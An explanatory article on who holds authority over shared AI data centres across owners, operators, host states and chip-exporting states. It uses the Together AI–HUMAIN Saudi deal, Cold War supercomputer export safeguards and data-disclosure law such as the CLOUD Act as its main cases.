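# Authority over shared AI computing across owners, legal systems and states

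## What shared AI computing is and who holds power over it

Shared AI computing is the use of the same large set of machines by several companies, governments or research groups, most of which do not own it. The machines are accelerators, chips specialised for the calculations needed to train and run AI, and companies install tens of thousands of them at a single site. The site may be in one country and its owner in another, the chips may need an export licence from a third, and the users may live anywhere with an internet connection. The host country, the owner, the licensing country and the users each have some power over the machines, but usually none of them has full control.

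On 31 August 2026 two companies announced an agreement of this kind. Together AI, a cloud company in San Francisco, and HUMAIN, a state-backed Saudi AI company, said in a joint release that they would build a 250-megawatt (MW) data centre in Saudi Arabia. They expected the partnership to bring in more than $5 billion of gross annualised revenue in its first year. The companies gave no number of chips in the release. Techstrong IT, a trade publication, put it at 120,000, with the first 7,000 due by November 2026 and the full allocation in 2027. The chips are HUMAIN's. Together AI will use them to serve its own customers and will give HUMAIN a portion of the revenue. (AMD and Cisco announced a plan with HUMAIN on the same day, also for up to 250 MW. Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI* lists it as a separate deal.)

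The parties are harder to classify by nationality than their addresses suggest. Since 1 November 2026 the Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has held 51% of HUMAIN and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Aramco's venture capital arm had already led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July, as Middle East AI News reported, so both parties to the contract have Saudi investors. American law also affects the deal. The partners did not name a chip maker, but HUMAIN's announced chip suppliers (Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm) are all American, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) notes that the kingdom depends on US export approvals for advanced AI chips. Techstrong IT reported US approval for an initial 35,000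 chips, less than a third of the number planned for the Together AI site alone.

### The machines and the work they do

The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Engineers first developed it to draw images, and AI researchers adopted it around 2010 to 2012 because it suited training neural networks, the technique behind most current AI. A cluster is a group of accelerators that works as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that operators usually keep a cluster's chips close together in one large data centre, because communication over distance wastes capacity. A data centre is a building that houses the chips and their electrical systems, cooling, networks and storage.

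A cloud service rents out such machines over the internet, and the customer may not know where they are. A workload is any computing job or service the customer runs on them. AI workloads are mainly of two kinds, training and inference. In training, the machines process very large amounts of data and adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well. In inference, the machines run the finished model to answer users' requests. One training run takes far more computing than one reply, but popular services produce so many replies that inference already took up most AI computing when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024.

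A training run produces a file, the trained model, which its owner can copy to another country, unlike 100,000 chips. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing computing on this contrast. An authority can count physical chips and deny people access to them, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to recall. Whoever controls a cluster therefore has to use that power before or during a training run, because the model may be elsewhere afterwards. An inference service needs machines for as long as it has users, so whoever can withdraw them keeps power over the service, at least until it finds other machines.

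### Why so many parties share the same machines

Few organisations can build large AI data centres alone. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled a 100 MW AI data centre over twelve years. They estimated its life-cycle value, the sum of its future cash flows discounted to the present, at about $10 billion. They caution that the model is more reliable for trends than for any single figure. Computing equipment makes up 70 to 80% of the capital cost, depending on the source. Amazon, Google and Meta can afford to own the computing they use, but most AI developers rent it, including some of the largest. OpenAI and Anthropic often run on computing that their investors Microsoft and Amazon have secured.

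Electricity has the same effect, though its price matters less than the wait for it. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American site $543million, while a doubling of its power price costs $441 million. The time from project approval to first operation ranges from about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, on an estimate that excludes the effects of the 2026 war with Iran, to 42 months in Germany. A company that needs capacity soon therefore looks for someone who already has a grid connection, possibly abroad. Vipul Prakash, Together AI's chief executive, gave a similar explanation for the Saudi agreement. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* quotes him telling the New York Times that American communities "don't want data centers in their backyards". He also pointed to cancelled projects and moratoriums.

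A data centre needs chips as well as electricity. A handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of the best AI chips, and the United States controls the export of most of them. In August 2025 Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* named access to these chips as one of the main hurdles to HUMAIN's growth. A firm with both an allocation from the manufacturer and a US export licence can charge others to use its chips.

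Idle time is also expensive, because an accelerator loses value as newer ones come out, whether or not anyone is using it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a site sells 70% of its chip-hours on average. Training keeps new chips almost fully busy, but the share falls as they age and move to inference. At the study's price of $10 per chip-hour, an operator would lose $9.6 million in revenue if 120,000 chips sat idle for eight hours. That price is probably too high for the Saudi site. Revenue of $5 billion a year from 120,000 chips comes to about $4.75 per chip for every hour of the year, which would roughly halve the loss. At either price, the operator has a strong reason to fill one customer's idle hours with another's work, and so to have many customers from many places. Semafor reported that only about 1% of HUMAIN's customers for AI processing were inside Saudi Arabia.

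### Five roles

The parties to an arrangement like this fall into five roles, each with its own kind of power over the machines.

| Role | Who holds it at the Together AI site | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Host state: the state on whose territory the machines stand | Saudi Arabia | Inspect, tax and regulate the site, or close it |
| Owner: the company or public body to which the machines belong | HUMAIN | Lease, sell or replace the machines and choose who runs them |
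| Operator: the company that runs the site or the cloud service on it | Together AI for the cloud service, HUMAIN for the infrastructure | Admit or refuse customers, schedule their workloads and cut them off |
| Supplier state: the state whose export law covers the chips | The United States, if the chips are American | Permit or refuse the export and attach conditions to it |
| Tenant: the person, company or government that runs workloads on someone else's machines | Together AI's customers | Choose the workload, within the contract, and take the results away |

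The labels describe what a party does at a particular site, so a party can have more than one label and can share a label with another party. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, is to be a foreign operator in Riyadh, where it and HUMAIN plan to provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 accelerators together, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025). Ownership can also be split. At Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, HUMAIN is developing a data centre with DataVolt, a Saudi infrastructure company that will own and operate the site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The first customer, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the initial 100 MW. According to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, Nebius is expected to bring its own Nvidia-based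 computing equipment. If it does, the building and the chips inside it will have different owners. Because the chips and the equipment around them account for most of the capital, it is best to use "owner" for whoever owns the machines and to name any landlord separately.

Tenants of shared computing can have tenants of their own, and there can be several layers of them. Together AI also rents from others. Under a $240 million agreement that IBM (2026) announced in August, it will use a cluster on IBM's cloud to run open-source models for its own customers. A company two steps away from the end user may know little about what its machines are computing, and the public may know less. Of the 84 MW that HUMAIN plans to build with Nvidia chips, 50 MW is for an American client that neither company has named.

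### An example cluster

In the Saudi agreements, the host state also backs the owner, and the tenant and its landlord share an investor, so it is hard to tell which power comes from which role. A hypothetical cluster can keep the roles separate.

Suppose a cluster draws 100 MW and contains 48,000 accelerators. It is located in state H and owned by a company from state O. A company from state S operates it, and state S also licensed the export of the chips. The tenants come from states A and B.

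The proportions match those of the real case, since 100 MW for 48,000 chips and 250 MW for 120,000 both come to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. This figure divides the whole site's power among its chips, so it covers more than the chips' own consumption. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, had a similar ratio in December 2025, when it was running an estimated 100,000 chips on just over 200 MW, or a little over 2 kilowatts each. The National's figures for HUMAIN's latest Nvidia order work out at 2.3 kilowatts per chip for the current generation and 3.3 for the next. At 3.3 kilowatts per chip, 100 MW would power only about 30,000. A 100 MW site is large but not exceptional. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest cluster in operation in March 2026 at about ten times that power, and they regard 100 MW as too small for training the most advanced models.

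Suppose the tenant from A wants half of the cluster for two months to train a model, and the government of H objects. The owner in O has title to every chip, which would settle most property disputes, but it has handed daily management to the operator, whose staff hold the passwords and decide what runs on which machine. The operator is bound by its contracts with the owner and the tenants, and by the law of its home state, S. S may have attached conditions to the chips before they were shipped. The tenant from B has paid for the other half and wants no interruption.

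The government of H looks stronger, because its police can reach the site and its power grid supplies it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list several advantages of hosting, including that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory. They also point out that a host does not automatically control the models that others train there, that the machines still depend on foreign chips, and that the AI systems depend on updates from their provider. Hosting also exposes the site to attack by H's enemies. In March 2026, Iran struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

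Sastry and colleagues observe that "sovereign" computing can mean either machines located in a country or machines that are both located there and owned by an organisation of that country. The example cluster is sovereign computing for H under the first meaning but for no country under the second, because it is located in H and its owner comes from O. The term therefore doesn't settle who may decide what the cluster does, and the answer is neither simply the owner nor simply the host.

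## Control over where machines stand and control over what they do

Everyone with a say over the example cluster decides either where its 48,000 accelerators stand or what they compute. Placement authority is the power to decide where machines stand, whether they stay there and whether anyone may move them. Use authority is the power to decide which workloads may run on the machines, for whom and on what conditions.

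Control over where machines stand depends on control over the building and whatever enters or leaves it. A government can grant or refuse a building permit and a grid connection, and the state that supplies the chips can allow or block their export. A utility can cut the electricity. Guards decide who may enter the halls. An owner can move its machines elsewhere if its contracts and the export licence allow it. A court or a police force can seize them.

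Control over what machines do works mostly through software between the user and the chip. An operator opens and closes accounts. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, admits or rejects each job under the operator's rules. Quotas limit how many accelerators a customer may use and for how long. Whoever holds the administrator passwords and cryptographic keys can change those rules. Terms of service list forbidden activities and give the operator legal grounds for cutting a customer off.

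Some means of control are more selective than others. Cutting the power to a data hall stops every job running there, whether a weather forecast or a weapons calculation, whereas closing an account stops only one customer's work. A power cut therefore belongs with control over where machines stand, though it also stops them from being used.

Businesses routinely separate control over where machines stand from control over what they do. Under colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in the same building. According to Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The landlord supplies electricity, cooling and network connections and can end a lease, but the tenants decide what their servers run. Together AI's planned role at HUMAIN's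 Saudi site is the opposite of the landlord's, because it will choose the customers.

| | Has use authority | Lacks use authority |
|---|---|---|
| Has placement authority | India, over the Param supercomputers it built for itself | A colocation landlord, over its tenants' servers |
| Lacks placement authority | Together AI, over HUMAIN's chips at the planned Saudi site | Indian aircraft engineers, over the American supercomputer at their country's weather service |

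Few parties fit their cell perfectly. For example, a landlord's lease may forbid certain uses, and several parties may each be able to refuse the same job. The two Indian cases result from an American policy that deliberately separated the authorities, which began with the Soviet Union.

### Cold War computers with foreign inspectors

OODA Loop's *The global chip war could turn into a cloud war* repeats an opinion article's short account of US supercomputer sales to the Soviet Union. According to that account, the United States allowed the sales only for weather forecasting, not for nuclear simulation, and required permanent foreign monitors. There were foreign monitors, but the account oversimplifies the rule on permitted uses. Washington also approved large computers for a truck factory and an airline, and it refused a very powerful one for weather forecasting.

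Until 1971 the West had a strict embargo on computer sales to the Soviet Union. Mario Daniels's article *Safeguarding Détente*, reprinted by the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD, 2024), describes how the embargo loosened. The test case was a physics institute at Serpukhov, where the Soviets wanted to install Western computers. In November 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission drew up the first list of "safeguards", measures to ensure that a computer there would be used only for scientific research and not for nuclear test calculations. American officials were unconvinced and refused a licence for an American machine in the summer of 1970. In November they vetoed a British one in CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, then persuaded President Nixon to reopen the case.

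From 1971, safeguards gave Western companies and the US government extensive inspection rights inside Soviet institutions. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign nuclear inspectors until 1986. Daniels attributes the difference to the Soviet need for computers. The country made about 800 in 1970, by a CIA estimate, compared with 16,000 in the United States.

National Security Decision Memorandum 247, a White House directive reproduced in Intelligence Community Staff's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), made safeguards part of general policy. For computers up to a set processing speed, approval would follow automatically 28 days after a government submitted the sale to CoCom, if the buyer promised peaceful use and free access and the seller visited monthly (quarterly for slower machines) and reported back. Above that speed, officials would judge each case and license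 only "demonstrably peaceful applications". The White House could also waive these rules. In October 1976 it approved a computer for China although the terms fell short of the required safeguards, partly because the Secretary of State considered the sale good foreign policy.

The conditions for one proposed sale show what the inspectors would have inspected. IBM wanted to supply a booking system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, sent the Secretary of Commerce a task force's report on the plan with his *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975). Under the draft conditions, Intourist would certify that it would use the machines only for civil purposes and would not pass them on without American permission. IBM's Western staff would have free access at all times. They would be resident for at least three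 years after the main computer was installed, and longer if Intourist's own functions did not yet take up at least 75% of the system's time. The computers would run IBM's unmodified operating system, which recorded how that time was used. Every month Intourist would send the US embassy in Moscow the figures for each processor, including idle hours, countersigned by an IBM employee.

The task force concluded that safeguards made diversion less likely but did not rule it out. The system had two linked computers and far more capacity than bookings needed on average, so the standby machine could do secret work with little chance that an outside observer would notice. Time records would give inspectors "some chance" of detecting a substantial diversion. IBM could disable floating-point arithmetic, which weapons calculations require, for about $50,000, but Soviet engineers could restore it by reloading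 a small disk and slightly changing the wiring. No safeguard could stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from using the booking data to follow travellers, because that work would run alongside Intourist's own. The task force also concluded that each additional installation raised the odds of a significant diversion going undetected.

The size of the machine matters here too. IBM would have had to account for unattended time only if its staff were absent for more than 25% of the hours a processor was on, or more than six hours a day for a processor that ran day and night. On the example cluster, the same tolerance would cover a quarter of the output, equivalent to 12,000 accelerators working full time.

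The American company Control Data spent three years trying to sell Moscow a $13 million Cyber 76 for a worldwide weather forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations, Time reported. It promised that its own technicians would tend the machine and that the software would raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. President Carter favoured the sale at first, but refused it despite these safeguards after Defense Department scientists objected. The Pentagon was already using an earlier model in the same series to decipher codes and track submarines. According to Daniels, sales of such powerful computers to the Soviet Union had stopped by the end of the 1970s. When they resumed, they were approved for civilian nuclear use. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990) describes a licence for six large computers to analyse the safety of power reactors.

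India got an American supercomputer for its weather service. It had wanted at least two to forecast the monsoon, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock. India eventually settled for a less powerful model than it had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In October 1987 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi told the American president that the supercomputer and India's Light Combat Aircraft had acquired "a special symbolic status" (Prime Minister of India, 1987). The conditions of sale were meant to keep the two projects separate.

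*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) recounts that the computer, made by Cray Research, stood in a forecasting centre in New Delhi under direct American security until 1994. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had asked to use it for urgent calculations on the combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. Stuart Auerbach of the Washington Post described the episode in a 1993 article, which *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints. Cray officials cited the episode as proof that safeguards worked. It is fair evidence that the rule held against engineers who asked openly, but newspapers would not have reported on a team that disguised missile work as meteorology.

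A second Indian sale fell through. The US government argued for two years over how to keep a $10 million Cray in Bangalore from doing weapons work, and in December 1992 India stopped waiting. By then it had spent a similar sum developing the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest version was 28 times as powerful as the disputed Cray, though far less powerful than the best Cray models. India could use it in its nuclear programme and sell it to anyone. Gary Milhollin, who ran an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had been vindicated, because a buyer's ability to make an inferior machine was no reason to sell it a superior one. He may have been right about weapons, but American authority over how India used the machines had depended on India's need for American computers, and it weakened as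 that need declined.

Monitoring of this kind outlasted the Cold War. When IBM sold supercomputers to China's weather service, the export licence required an American citizen to check the logs. The Next Platform interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, the employee who did this. Every three months he sorted the jobs by user and application and wrote a report, which IBM passed to the US government. He never saw anything suspicious. The logs listed each program's name and running time, but he noted that nobody would label a file as a nuclear explosion. China also had other supercomputers for secret work, so clean logs on the IBM machines are weak evidence about what the monitoring deterred.

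All these arrangements depended on knowing where the computer was, being able to enter the room and having few enough users to watch. CoCom often lost track of equipment after it left the factory, because of false declarations and shipments through third countries, as Galeev and Sastry explain in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that American officials first voted against selling Israel a Cray for the site because their staff could not visit the machine to safeguard it. They approved the sale after Washington raised the speed at which a computer counted as a supercomputer, so that this one no longer needed a security plan.

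University scientists were to share another Cray, intended for Israel, over a network, and the number of users caused a dispute. An official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* said safeguards were "impossible with such wide access". Cray countered that a bomb designer would not risk exposing secret data on an open network. A commercial AI cloud is much more like that shared machine than the weather centre in New Delhi, so a resident inspector checking logs would be less useful there.

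### Whether the site decides everything

The foreign inspectors in Moscow and New Delhi were guests, and their hosts could have shown them the door. This suggests an objection to the whole idea of separate use authority:

1. Every workload needs machines with electricity, cooling and a network connection.
2. Whoever holds the site can cut these off, or remove the machines, before a distant party can respond.
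3. Anyone who can make a workload impossible can set conditions for allowing it.
4. Anyone who can touch a machine can make it do other work.
5. So whoever holds the site has the final say over every use, and anyone else's use authority lasts only as long as the site's holder tolerates it.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline, and that local law may let a government compel companies to disclose data or alter operations. The damage from an outage depends on the workload. An inference service with copies of its model in other countries can continue with less capacity, while a training run that fills the cluster stops.

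Turning the ability to stop work into conditions on that work is harder than the argument implies. A host that closes a site loses the income from it and deters future investors. If H objects only to the training run of the tenant from A, switching off the cluster would also stop the tenant from B. To stop only A's tenant, H needs the operator to identify the machines that tenant is using and close its account. H can order the operator to do this, but H is then relying on an instrument of use authority that the operator controls, and the operator is also subject to the law of S.

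The claim about touching a machine covers two abilities that should be kept separate: power to stop, which means preventing some or all use, and power to direct, which means making the machines do a chosen job. A soldier can stop a cluster at the main switch, but to direct it, his government needs the administrator passwords or a way round them, software that can coordinate thousands of chips, engineers who know the installation and a supply of spare parts. To run the tenant's AI service, it also needs the model weights (the numbers that training produced), which encryption may keep unreadable even to someone who has the disks.

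Parties far from the site can also have the power to stop the machines. If the United States suspected serious diversion at Intourist, it could order IBM to withdraw its staff and end all support. The draft conditions made this a real but slow threat, because after the first year IBM would keep no more than four months' worth of spare parts on site. A more recent order took effect much faster. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Washington ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most capable models, and the models briefly went offline worldwide without anyone having to enter a data centre. The interruption also affected people the order was not aimed at, and some foreign demand reportedly moved to Chinese open-source models.

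The objection is stronger where the host has skilled people. The Intourist task force expected Soviet engineers to be able to direct the machine themselves, by restoring a disabled function and putting idle capacity to other work, so it wanted IBM to train no more than six system programmers. A state with good engineers could also wipe seized accelerators and, given time, install its own software, even if it never got a tenant's model to run. Physical access also allows theft without a takeover. Shah and Feldman warn that a technician doing routine maintenance could plant a listening device or swap in an altered component. Holding the site therefore gives the host an immediate veto and an opportunity to spy, but the host can direct the machines only as far as its own expertise allows. On the first day of a crisis, only the operator could both stop the whole cluster and give it a different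 job.

### Attacks from outside and the choice of location

Iran had neither placement authority nor use authority over Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, but it could stop them from running because they were within range of its weapons. On 1 March 2026, its drones damaged three of them in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it. AWS confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Balents calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history.

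Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This claim comes from a combatant justifying its own attack. The Guard then listed dozens of further targets run by Microsoft, Google and other American companies. If an attacker does select sites by their use, one tenant's military workload puts every other tenant in the building at risk, including those who don't know about it. Balents therefore regards mixing commercial and military work in one facility as a liability. As Brookings observes, no agreement with a host state can guarantee the physical safety of the machines, and reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

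The Brookings paper, published on 3 August 2026 as the first in a planned nine-month series, opens with the strikes. It covers which assets and workloads can go in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, but leaves aside whether infrastructure for the most advanced AI should ever be abroad. Any answer would make placement depend on use. An inference service benefits from being near its users, because distance delays its replies, while a training run can be almost anywhere. According to the paper, the risks are greatest at sites that develop frontier models, where so much value is concentrated in one facility.

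In the example, there is good reason to host a service that answers H's own residents in H, and H has good reason to keep it running. The tenant from A, however, would be leaving an unfinished and possibly very valuable model in a single building for two months, under a government that objects to it. Conditions could reduce some of the tenant's risks. Encryption helps against theft, and keeping copies of the half-trained model in another country limits what a shutdown can destroy, but neither prevents a drone strike or a power cut.

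Brookings has not yet answered its question. Its paper, written with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, considers only the risks to the United States. A host state would list different risks, with a remote shutdown like the one in June near the top. Brookings expects the answer to depend on the host's laws, its alignment with Washington, and whether an American or a foreign cloud company runs the site.

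## Ownership, jurisdiction and effective national control

The company from O owns the example cluster, the operator from S runs it, and the cluster is in H. A government that wants something done there can rely on ownership, legal authority or the practical ability to make it happen.

Ownership is a right in private law. The company from O can sue anyone who takes its machines, but its ownership gives O's government no say over them unless the government is itself a shareholder, as Saudi Arabia's is in HUMAIN. Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make rules, judge cases or enforce orders, and a state can have it over machines that none of its citizens own. Effective control is the practical ability to make something happen at the site, regardless of the law. A state has effective control if its police can reach the switch, or if the people who hold the passwords will do as it asks.

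*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) draws a similar distinction between legal sovereignty, which includes jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and carry them out. Operational sovereignty is close to effective control. Legal sovereignty, however, combines ownership and jurisdiction, which are separate in the example cluster, where a company from O holds title to the chips but H has the most obvious legal claim.

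### The grounds for a legal claim

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, take theirs from an American legal reference work, the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*. Four of these grounds matter for computing:

- Territory: a state may regulate what happens within its borders.
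- Effects: it may regulate conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects within its borders.
- Nationality: it may regulate its own citizens and companies, wherever they act.
- Protection: it may regulate some conduct abroad, even by foreigners, that threatens its security or basic functions of government.

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them, which is much narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state has wide freedom to make rules about events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. So S may forbid its companies to train certain models anywhere in the world, but its police may not enter a data hall in H to stop them without H's permission. S has to enforce the rule at home, against the operator's headquarters, directors and bank accounts.

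| State | Ground for its claim | Whom it can compel at home | What it cannot reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | Territory | Staff at the site, the landlord, the electricity company | Passwords and administrators abroad |
| O | Nationality of the owner | The owner | The daily running of the machines, which the owner has handed over |
| S | Nationality of the operator | The operator's managers and engineers | The building |
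| A and B | Nationality of the tenants | Each its own tenant | The machines, and the other tenant |
| A state that a workload harms | Effects, or protection | Anyone involved who has staff or assets there | Everyone else |

The last row describes a state with no part in the arrangement. Suppose the tenant from B used its half of the cluster to attack the power grid of a distant country. That country would have strong grounds for making the attack a crime, but it would need help from H or S to stop the attack.

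Company structure can give states more grounds to claim authority over the cluster. If the operator works through a subsidiary registered in H, the subsidiary is a national of H, while its parent remains a national of S. H can then give the subsidiary orders on grounds of both territory and nationality, and S can order the parent to use its control of the subsidiary. The users' home states may also claim authority, to protect the data that the cluster stores about those users.

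H is the only state in the table that can both make a rule for the site and send someone in to enforce it. The idea that governments can regulate AI through computing power rests partly on this advantage. According to *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), a state with AI computing on its soil probably has a better chance of making AI systems follow its rules than a state with none. Richardson and colleagues doubt that location is so decisive. In their account, a state can turn a legal claim into actual control only through enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements, and the company may have stronger reasons to cooperate with its home state than with the host state.

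### How often the operator is foreign

To find out how common this is, Richardson and colleagues collected data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. During the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign computing projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies to build them. They found projects in 123 countries and checked every entry by hand. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Few projects published their chip counts, so the study used investment, $360 billion in total, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

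| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value. The average dollar value of their projects was about four times that of the rest. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, eight had Chinese operators but no American ones, and only five had both. Saudi Arabia was one of the five, so the United States and China could each have a claim, through different companies, on computing in the country.

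The largest gap in the data is that the researchers could not name an operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the investment. The American share by value would be 48% if American companies ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator it is about 75%, but known operators may not be typical, since a press release is more likely to mention Microsoft than an obscure local firm. The search question may also have skewed the results toward large companies, because it asked specifically about partnerships with them.

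Investment is also a rough measure of capacity. A dollar buys more computing where labour is cheap or the buyer gets a bulk discount, and some of the money was for projects not yet built. Some governments, China's in particular, publish little about their supercomputers, so the Chinese figures are probably too low. The researchers call their result an initial estimate, and it predates the large Gulf agreements of 2025 and 2026.

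*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a newer but narrower count from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers 185 government-backed projects, with data to June 2026. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. American companies therefore take part in roughly half of the projects that governments describe as serving national independence. This share is not comparable with the 48% above, because a partner may only sell chips or servers. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April, which could mean more independence or less disclosure.

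The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, one of the projects in the index, shows that a project can be labelled sovereign without being fully under national control. A government department sponsors it, and a local company, Core42, provides the infrastructure. The American company Oracle operates the cloud service on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. This arrangement lets Abu Dhabi keep its data inside the emirate, but the United States still has jurisdiction over Oracle.

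### Territory, provider and chip vendor

The word "sovereign" can refer to any of three levels, which *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) proposes to measure separately: how much AI computing is located on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips do the computing. The paper uses a census of nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together represent about 70% of the world market.

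ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the providers had 225 cloud regions, each a cluster of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI accelerators. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suited to training. When the researchers also required the provider to be domestic, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries still qualified. According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford research, only the United States and China have AI accelerators from domestic suppliers.

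| Level | Countries that qualify in the census | Answer for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 33 | H |
| Provider | The US, China and a few European countries | O by ownership, S by operation |
| Chip vendor | The US and China | S, if the vendor comes from the state that licensed the export |

At the second level, the example cluster has two answers, depending on whether ownership or operation counts. The study's abstract refers to the companies that own the data centres, while a passage quoted by ITPro refers to the firms that operate them. The difference hardly matters for Amazon or Alibaba, which usually do both, but it matters a great deal at a site like HUMAIN's, where the owner is Saudi and Together AI will run the cloud service. A government that bought a data centre to gain independence might find that owning it was less useful than operating it.

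The census counts regions regardless of size, so a small installation of old chips counts as much as a huge cluster. It also omits local providers, whose contribution the researchers say may be meaningful. It is better at showing which countries lack such regions than how much computing capacity the others have.

The three levels give a state different powers, on different timescales. A state can inspect machines on its territory and cut them off the same day. Through authority over the operator, it can demand a tenant's data or the closure of a tenant's account, also within hours. Authority over the chip vendor affects the next delivery, spare parts and software updates, but it seldom stops a job already running. Export licences can also add conditions on use. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that which level matters most depends on what a government wants. A government that fears foreign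 surveillance should focus most on the operator, while one that fears being unable to expand should worry more about chips.

### Orders to hand over data

Most law on foreign authority over data centres deals with disclosure, because it developed from criminal investigations in which the evidence was on a server abroad. The leading dispute began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug-trafficking case. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which it stored in Dublin.

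The US government argued that it could demand the emails because Microsoft was an American company whose staff could retrieve them from the United States without entering the Irish data centre. Microsoft argued that the search would take place in Ireland, where the data was, so the government should ask Ireland for help under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. In July 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed with Microsoft, finding no sign that Congress meant warrants under the Stored Communications Act of 1986 to apply abroad.

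The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018 but never decided it. In March Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and the court dismissed the old case as moot.

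The act's test is close to effective control. If the provider can get at the data, it doesn't matter who owns the server or where it is. A European company with enough business in the United States can also fall under the act. Customers of an American provider don't escape it by moving their data to Europe. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026), a legal opinion the University of Cologne wrote for Germany's interior ministry found that the duty to disclose extends to data in EU data centres. Richardson and colleagues name China as another state whose laws oblige its companies to give the government data wherever they store it.

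European Union rules restrict compliance with foreign demands for data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court judgment or official decision that requires personal data to be handed over can be recognised or enforced only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The regulation's other grounds for transferring data abroad still apply, so the ban isn't absolute. A company that makes an unlawful transfer risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

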